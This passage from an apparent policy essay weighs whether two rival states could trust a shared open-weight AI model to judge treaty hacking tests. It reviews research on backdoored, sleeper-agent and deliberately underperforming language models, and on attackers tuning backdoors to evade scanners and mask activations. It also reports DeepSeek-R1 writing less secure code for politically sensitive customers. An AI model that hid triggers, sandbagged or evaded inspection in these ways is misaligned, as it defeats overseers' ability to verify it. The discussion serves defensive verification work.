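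A could probably get around these comparisons by choosing when to plant the backdoor. If A's company planted it during pre-training, both the raw model and the finished model would have it. If the company planted it later, the difference between the two models would also include all the changes that turned the raw model into a capable agent.

Haselhorst and colleagues do not need an earlier version of the suspect model. They take a different public model that they trust, possibly from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. They then run the suspect model and the copy on 518 groups of new prompts to see where the two differ most.

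One backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues tested made the model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The list scored 0.74 for this backdoor, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first and a random order scored 0.01. It scored 0.34 for a sleeper agent triggered by a rare string. The researchers also trained the suspect, as an attacker might, to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. This hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. The result is among the more promising ones for an inspector, although they tried only one such attack and B would have to include prompts fairly close to A's trigger.

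### Searching against an opponent

The UK AI Security Institute's contest on deliberate underperformance by models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), is the clearest test against people trying to defeat detection. The team that built the models could choose its methods specifically to defeat the team searching for underperformance. It also gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract false accusations.

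The searchers first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. Probes pointed to deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also responded to the odd habits. The searchers then had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing would do on average. One team and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result shows that access to weights doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

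In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest closer in scale to the treaty case. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by a contestant, the organisers spent 20,000 GPU hours planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Contestants received the full weights and a service that let them query the models and read their activations. They also had a much smaller model to practise on.

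*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports, from the organisers' update, that about 15 people found the practice backdoor and three found the full trigger and behaviour in the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the model responded with the next board. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant reports partial success from working directly on the weights after prompts and activations had not helped.

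There were false alarms too. *My attempt* reports that adding "Hello." as a standing instruction made the first model write an insecure password check, while adding "bananas" didn't. The effect was repeatable and looked just like a backdoor, but it wasn't the one Jane Street had planted. Jane Street hid the triggers from contestants but presumably wanted somebody to succeed, which a hostile developer would not.

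In July 2026, another organiser offered $51,200 for finding a backdoor in one of seven very small models, all designed to look statistically alike. ArianVR claims in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* that every open-source scanner the organiser tried rated all seven models clean, and that several ranked a clean model more suspicious than the backdoored one. The claim comes from an organiser advertising a contest, but the result is what one would expect when the person hiding the backdoor can test it against the scanners.

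Before publishing the evaluator, A's company could run every public scanner on the weights and adjust the backdoor until none of them found it, just as A could rehearse its evidence against a public evaluator. But A can't change the weights once they are public, and B can keep testing them with methods invented after A planted the backdoor. This is a reason to prefer an evaluator that has been public for a while, if an older model is capable enough.

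### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If B could reliably remove whatever is hidden in the evaluator, it might not care what that was. In the UK contest, the searchers restored each underperforming model's full ability by retraining it on a single correct example from the test, but retraining on examples from other tasks didn't work.

This result doesn't carry over well to an evaluator with a backdoor. The models in the contest underperformed unless they received a password, so training them on ordinary test questions targeted the underperformance directly. A backdoored evaluator works properly until the trigger appears, so there is nothing to correct in its answers to ordinary examples. This may be part of why the usual safety training failed on sleeper agents.

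Some methods therefore try to provoke the bad behaviour without the trigger. In targeted latent adversarial training, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists as a possible remedy, researchers disturb the model's activations in whatever way makes it misbehave, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. This requires a description of the misbehaviour, which is easy to give for writing insecure code but not for giving up slightly too early.

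*BackFlush* (2026) reports larger effects. Cleaning reduced the triggers' success rate from 95–99% to less than 1%, with little damage to the model's language. The triggers included typos, repeated words and phrases. Its detection method uses the finding that a model with one backdoor learns a new one more easily. The detection results are for a model with 1 billion weights. These standard triggers are also a much easier target than a backdoor a state had built to survive cleaning.

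Researchers can measure success in these experiments because they know the trigger and can try it again after cleaning the model. B wouldn't know A's trigger, but it could plant several backdoors of its own in a copy of the evaluator, clean the copy and see which ones survived. If none did, the cleaning would probably have removed A's backdoor too, provided it was similar to B's.

#### Training a new model from the old one

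A more drastic option is distillation, in which B trains a different model on the suspect model's answers and then discards the suspect model. If B uses only ordinary prompts, the trigger will probably never appear, so the new model will have no examples of the bad behaviour to learn from.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on another model's filtered outputs isn't always safe. They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything suspicious from the sequences, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the data contained only numbers. They call this subliminal learning. The title of a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, states that subliminal learning can also transfer learned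 capabilities and backdoors.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a simplified version of the result: if two models start from the same weights, a small step of training on the first model's output pulls the second towards the first, whatever the data is about. B should therefore distil into an unrelated model. That wouldn't remove a bias visible in the answers themselves, because the new model would learn it in the normal way.

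The unrelated model would have to be trustworthy and nearly as capable as the suspect model. If B had such a model, it might as well propose the unrelated model as the evaluator.

### How much a clean scan should reassure B

Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that the evaluator has a backdoor, and a scanner then finds nothing. If p is the initial suspicion, d the share of backdoors that the scanner catches and f its false-alarm rate, the remaining suspicion is

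p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. With d = 80% and f = 5%:

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.010 / 0.9125 ≈ 1.1%

If the scanner catches only 10% of backdoors, B's suspicion barely moves:

| | Scanner catches 80% | Scanner catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B's suspicion before the scan | 5% | 5% |
| After a clean result | 1.1% | 4.7% |
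| After an alarm | 46% | 9.5% |

Even with the better scanner, an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true, so an alarm couldn't count as proof under the treaty. A second scanner of the same quality would reduce the 1.1% to about 0.2% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both scanners missed the same backdoors, the second would add almost nothing.

B's main difficulty is deciding which column applies. The published results depend heavily on what the people who planted the behaviour were trying to do:

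| Test | Did the builders try to defeat the search? | What the search found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | No | 36 of 41 backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour | 22–51% of runs, depending on how they trained the model | Not measured |
| Jane Street, large models | They hid the triggers as a puzzle | 1 of 3 in full | Several reported, no rate |
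| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Yes | 1 of 2 underperforming models | 3 of 3 honest models |

The tests differ too much for these figures to form a trend. Still, the 80% column looks reasonable for a careless attacker or an outsider using a standard method, and the 10% column seems closer to what B should assume about a government that has tried all the public scanners itself. The initial 5% is also a judgement. If A's own company had made the evaluator, B might start at 30%, and a clean result would lower that to 8% with the better scanner and 29% with the worse one.

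Banerjee and Aarne consider auditing methods significantly underdeveloped. Among other defences, they recommend monitoring the model in use and blocking bad behaviour, on the assumption that nobody may ever be certain the model is clean. In the treaty case, that would mean checking the evaluator's work during each test.

### How much doubt governments have accepted

Governments have faced this kind of leftover doubt before. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it would risk to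 reduce it, rather than results from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks on a full ban failed.

Opponents of the ban could also point to a real method of cheating, which was to muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces it left, but opponents could assume the conditions most favorable to cheating and argue that any remaining chance of success ruled out the ban. Opponents of an AI evaluator could use the theorems about undetectable backdoors in the same way, even though none of them covers a leading language model.

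The treaty that the two countries signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections. A and B could divide the evaluator's results in a similar way. They could accept a report that a model took over the practice network, because the network's records would confirm it, but not treat the evaluator's failure to elicit a takeover as proof that the model was safe.

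## Whether national origin matters once the weights are public

Since inspection can't rule out everything a maker might have planted, A and B will want to know who made the evaluator. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so suppose that A is China, B is the United States, and the evaluator comes from a Chinese company.

### What the maker loses when it publishes

The company behind a closed model can cut off a customer, change the model suddenly and record every question. Once B has copied an open model's weights to its own computers, the developer can do none of this to that copy. To assess GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.AI's service.

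Critics of Chinese models mostly accept that running a model locally limits its maker's reach. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), two US House committees accepted, in an otherwise alarmed report, that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company runs the model on American servers. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy agrees that Beijing can't tamper with a locally hosted model. The maker would have even less reach at a sealed test site, because only the verdict leaves the site.

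That deals with anything the maker might do after publication. What it did beforehand is still in the file.

### One file from two publishers

If a Chinese company and a Swiss university each publish a set of weights and the two files have the same hash, the files are identical. Any backdoor in one is also in the other, and both give the same answers on matching machines. An American inspector who accepts the Swiss download therefore has no technical reason to refuse the Chinese one.

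The inspector could still ask how two publishers came to have the same file. The university may have copied the company's release, and then the Swiss name adds no assurance unless the university also examined the model. The company may instead have copied the university's release. Or both may have run the same published training code on the same published data and produced identical bits. That would be strong evidence that the file came from that data, since a secretly altered model would almost certainly have a different hash.

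So the name on the download page doesn't matter, but who trained the model might. Suppose B puts the chance of a backdoor at 20% if a Chinese company did the training and 2% if a Swiss university did. (Both numbers are invented.) B then runs a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate, and it finds nothing. By the formula used earlier for a clean scan, B's remaining suspicion would be:

| Share of backdoors the scanner catches | Chinese company (20% before) | Swiss university (2% before) |
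|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

The maker's identity is most of what B has to go on when its scanner is poor, but B would hardly need it if the scanner were nearly perfect. This supports the view that origin is evidence only about what inspection leaves unsettled. On that view, being Chinese isn't a defect in a model, and it should count for less as inspection improves. Today's scanners are weak against a capable state, so for now origin counts for a lot. It may also make a clean scan less reassuring, because a government's backdoor would probably be harder to find than an amateur's.

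Chinese officials might start from different estimates than American officials, such as a 2% chance that the Chinese company tampered with its model and a 20% chance that an American company did. The two governments could run the same scan, get the same clean result and still disagree about the model.

#### Knowledge that isn't in the file

One objection is that a model's maker knows things the weights don't reveal, such as what was in the training data, where earlier versions failed and how its own testers broke the model. The Chinese government could ask a Chinese company for all of that. According to the security firm CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), Chinese law already requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

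Even an evaluator with no backdoors would therefore favour A slightly, because A would know better how to get material past it. B could narrow this gap by studying the weights, and a fully open release would close most of it, but scanning for backdoors could not. So I think the thesis needs qualifying, because a model's origin is also evidence about who else understands it.

The thesis also requires states to be able to inspect the model. A small member of a multilateral treaty may have neither the computers nor the staff to do so. It would have to rely on someone else's inspection, and its choice would depend on whether it trusted the American inspectors, the Chinese ones or neither.

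### What Chinese training has left in the weights

Anyone with the weights can directly measure some effects of a model's national origin. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". If every government refused to rely on foreign AI, no two states could share an evaluator.

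Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions by then, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

Just Security's essay says CAISI has found that this alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's Kimi results don't fit this claim well. The model was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored model CAISI had tested, but CAISI called it relatively uncensored in the other three languages. Later assessments don't settle the matter, because CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 has no censorship test and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI covers only hacking.

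An evaluator in a hacking test has no reason to discuss Taiwan, so these scores matter less for a treaty than they would for a search engine. Resistance to hijacking matters more, because the evaluator has to read text written by A's model. Just Security's essay says Chinese models are more susceptible to such attacks. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. In an automated search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. A measurement like this is a better guide for B than a generalisation about Chinese models.

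### Political words and insecure code

Political training might also affect work unrelated to politics, which would be more worrying. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 for this effect by giving it 50 programming tasks. The researchers ran the raw weights themselves, which ruled out any filter in DeepSeek's app. They varied one irrelevant detail in each task, the customer, who might be a financial institution or a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 versions of each task and five attempts at each version, they collected 30,250 answers per model. An AI judge rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

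When the prompt mentioned no customer, 19% of R1's answers had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing.

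The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. With 250 answers for each version of the customer, the difference of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8, and one or two of the 120 versions would show a rise that large by chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole pattern, because the significant effects CrowdStrike names involve groups and places that are politically sensitive in China.

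There are several possible explanations:

- **Sabotage.** DeepSeek could have trained the model to write bad code for certain customers. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely.
- **A side effect of censorship.** Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that the association spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.
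- **Thin data.** R1 may simply have seen less good code in contexts that mention Tibet. CrowdStrike doesn't discuss this explanation, and its experiment doesn't exclude it.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. For a treaty test, the cause matters less than the effect, because an evaluator that performs worse on certain material gives bad verdicts whether or not anyone intended it. A and B could keep political names out of the practice network, and could also give the evaluator pairs of tests that differ only in the names. They would need about 410 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 19% to 27%. AISI estimated that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so running both versions would cost about $38,000, which is trivial for a government.

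Knowing the model's origin helped CrowdStrike decide which triggers to test. Its researchers acknowledge that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and that other models may have their own triggers. Chinese inspectors examining an American evaluator would need a different list of possible triggers, perhaps starting with the names of Chinese companies under US sanctions.

### Whether retraining removes the effects

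Two American companies retrained DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 to remove its censorship. Perplexity published a version called R1 1776, and Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1, which by Microsoft's account answered 99.3% of prompts on previously blocked topics. Retraining can remove a behaviour that people know about and can write training examples to counter.

Retraining may not remove censorship completely. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model resisted censorship, but some refusals aligned with the Chinese Communist Party returned when the weights were rounded more coarsely. A and B would therefore have to test the exact file they planned to use.

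Both companies did this work before CrowdStrike published its study, so their results don't show whether retraining also removed the insecure code. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on the retrained models would be an easy way to find out.

Safety training is also easy to undo. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a test, described in the House report, of the newest open-weight model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. But refusals are visible, and the testers knew what they wanted to remove. The sleeper-agent experiments give much less reason to expect retraining to remove a backdoor nobody had found.

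### Whose model a retrained model is

An American firm could train a Chinese model further and publish the result under its own name. Something similar has happened, according to Bot Mutiny, which says the House report found that Anysphere, the American maker of the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

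A customs officer might need a single answer to the question of whose model this is. A and B don't, because they can ask what each maker could have put in. Let p₁ be the chance that the first maker planted a backdoor, s the chance that it survived the retraining, and p₂ the chance that the second maker planted one. If these are independent, the chance that the final model has at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁s)(1 − p₂)

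Suppose each side puts 20% on the other country's company and 2% on its own, and a backdoor has an even chance of surviving:

| | Before the American retraining | After it |
|---|---|---|
| American suspicion | 20% | 12% |
| Chinese suspicion | 2% | 21% |

When one side retrains a model to ease its own doubts, it mostly gives the other side reason to doubt the model instead. The firm that does the retraining could prevent much of that doubt by publishing its retraining data and code. China could then search the data, repeat the retraining from the original weights and compare hashes, which would take far less computation than repeating the model's whole training.

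A model can also influence another model that is trained on its answers, even if the two share no weights. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. The smaller model showed largely the same biases as R1, and they were often stronger. An inspector who checked only where the original weights came from would have classified it as American.

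Chinese models, in turn, have learned from American ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call this the core of the companies' development strategy. If they are right, Beijing has some reason to check Chinese models for behaviors they acquired from American ones.

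A treaty could require a record of every model and dataset used to build the evaluator. The House committees recommend a similar provenance standard and "AI bill of materials" for American buyers. Such a record would help when the maker is honest, but the Composer 2 case shows how easily a company can leave out a component.

### Suspicion of a government's own models

So far each state has trusted its own companies. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, explain why that might be a mistake. The American agencies able to test models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which also has considerable leverage over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The executive also controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases.

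These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or to a developer, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. Dillingham and colleagues expect that a company might make its model loyal to the president without being asked, if it thought this would help it win a contract. They don't present evidence that any company has done so. They propose an independent technical team that would test government models and report to Congress.

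In an arms control agreement, a biased evaluator could mislead people at home as well as the rival state. A president who wanted to leave the treaty could use a domestic evaluator that tended to report violations, and one who wanted to keep it could use an evaluator that tended to miss them. Either would mislead the legislature, which has to vote on the treaty and fund it. An opposition party might reasonably prefer a foreign open-weight model that its own experts could run to a domestic closed model that only the executive could examine. China has no comparable opposition, but its leaders could also worry about being misled by a ministry or company that reports to them.

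### Who supplies the next version

The current evaluator will fall behind within months, and replacing it will involve its maker again. A company that released a model for programmers in 2026 had little reason to rig an arms control test. Once A and B have adopted that model, the company knows that the next version may be used for the same purpose, and so does every intelligence service that could put pressure on the company. B should therefore be more suspicious of the second version than of the first, even if the company and the scan results are the same.

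For now, a replacement would probably be Chinese as well. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Bot Mutiny reports that in the latest ranking the House committees had seen, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon has since released Ergo, but it trails the best Chinese model. Barry found that the leading open-weight model for hacking on Epoch AI's index is also Chinese.

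Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, or attach conditions to them. Kimi K3's licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A treaty secretariat wouldn't be such a business, but a later licence might have different terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's China committee, says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

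On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. An evaluator that A and B had already downloaded would be unaffected. A future one might need a licence, so Beijing could influence whether B got it. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

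The US government could interrupt the supply too, by restricting what American developers publish or what American inspectors may use. A treaty could reduce this risk by approving models from several countries and letting the parties keep using the old evaluator if they can't agree on a new one. The old evaluator would remain as trustworthy as before, but it would become less able to test new models over time.

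### What legislatures will accept

In the summer of 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies successfully campaigned against the idea. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The same month, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

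The House report of 20 November goes further. According to Bot Mutiny, it recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work for federal agencies, with waivers only in limited cases. If Congress enacted the ban, American inspectors would need a waiver to run a Chinese evaluator, however well it had done in their own tests. The report comes from two Republican chairmen, and Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so its recommendations may not be adopted. But distrust of Chinese technology exists in both parties, and a treaty would need support from both.

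The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that models are worse because a company can download, adapt and rename one, making it much harder to track down than hardware.

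That concern is reasonable for thousands of businesses, but it applies much less to one evaluator at one site, where both governments know the hash and can delete the file. Switching models would also be less disruptive. DoorDash told the committees that it might need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but a treaty's evaluator would need regular replacement anyway.

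American law offers two other precedents. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and that the software had privileged access to its users' computers. In January 2025 the department barred a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars from makers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Antivirus software keeps connecting to its maker's servers and receiving updates, which a file of weights at a sealed site doesn't. The legal reasoning in the Kaspersky case therefore applies poorly to such a file, though a legislator might not care about the difference.

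Just Security's essay would use both precedents, but it calls for published tests first. It proposes standards that any model could meet, "American or foreign", and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close. Such tests would put the thesis about origin into practice, except that they would also measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A Chinese evaluator could fail on that measure and still be an excellent judge of hacking ability.

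#### Objections that no test could answer

A legislator could accept test results showing that a Chinese evaluator's verdicts are right and still vote against adopting it. Adoption would bring prestige to its maker and might seem to reward a company accused of copying American models. The maker might also be under American sanctions. Z.AI, for example, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to companies the department considers a threat to US interests.

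The thesis that origin is only evidence doesn't cover such reasons or show that they are mistaken. Separating them from doubts about the verdict is still useful. A senator who fears a backdoor might change their mind after better inspection or a second evaluator from another country, but neither would satisfy a senator who objects to honouring a sanctioned company, so the negotiators would need to find a different model.

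#### How it looks from China and from third countries

Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a translated American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, with an introduction by the magazine Beijing Cultural Review. The introduction argues that the United States has long controlled much of the world's software, payment systems and satellite positioning and can use them as weapons, as when Russia lost access to some American software after the invasion of Ukraine. It sees talk of security threats as lobbying to suppress China. This is one magazine's view, but a government that shared it would be unlikely to accept inspections that relied on a closed American model.

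The House report quotes Chinese sources to support the opposite fear, so each side can point to evidence that the other wants to make it dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

Third countries have reason to be wary of both Chinese and American models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security's essay. American services can cut off a country's access, which is part of the appeal of having a model's weights. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand building its own speech models, and Switzerland has its own model, Apertus. A Swiss evaluator might be the easiest politically for everyone to accept. It would also be much weaker than the models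 it had to test, so A and B would miss more of those models' abilities in exchange for fewer arguments about who made the evaluator.

### Open models as a first subject for cooperation

After the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, Loke and Casper argued in The Wire China that the United States and China should start with open-weight models. Researchers in either country can download the other's models and check whether they meet a standard, without special access or much trust. Both governments want their open-model industries to thrive, and a disaster caused by one open model could turn the public in both countries against open models.

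The two governments have already begun parts of this work separately. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully, and a government-affiliated think tank has tested 15 open programming models for misuse and other risks. CAISI has been testing Chinese models against American ones. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that would meet regularly to share concerns and methods. The group might lead to common standards for high-risk open models, and later to limits on closed ones.

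They also see that either side might be tempted to write safety standards that its rival's models would fail. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they blunt American chip controls, and American officials worry about losing their lead. Just Security's essay, which calls on Washington to "degrade China's AI developers", suggests there may be little goodwill. MacCarthy is more hopeful about narrow, technical cooperation, but wants the United States to require AI sold there to comply with its safety rules, so that China has something to gain from an agreement.

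A working group could also compare evaluators, a task that Loke and Casper don't mention. American and Chinese specialists could separately test the same few open-weight models, some from each country, as evaluators of practice models whose abilities they already knew. If the two teams agreed about which evaluators were accurate, their governments would have a shortlist before they had a treaty. If they disagreed, they could exchange their test material and find out why, since none of it would have to be secret.
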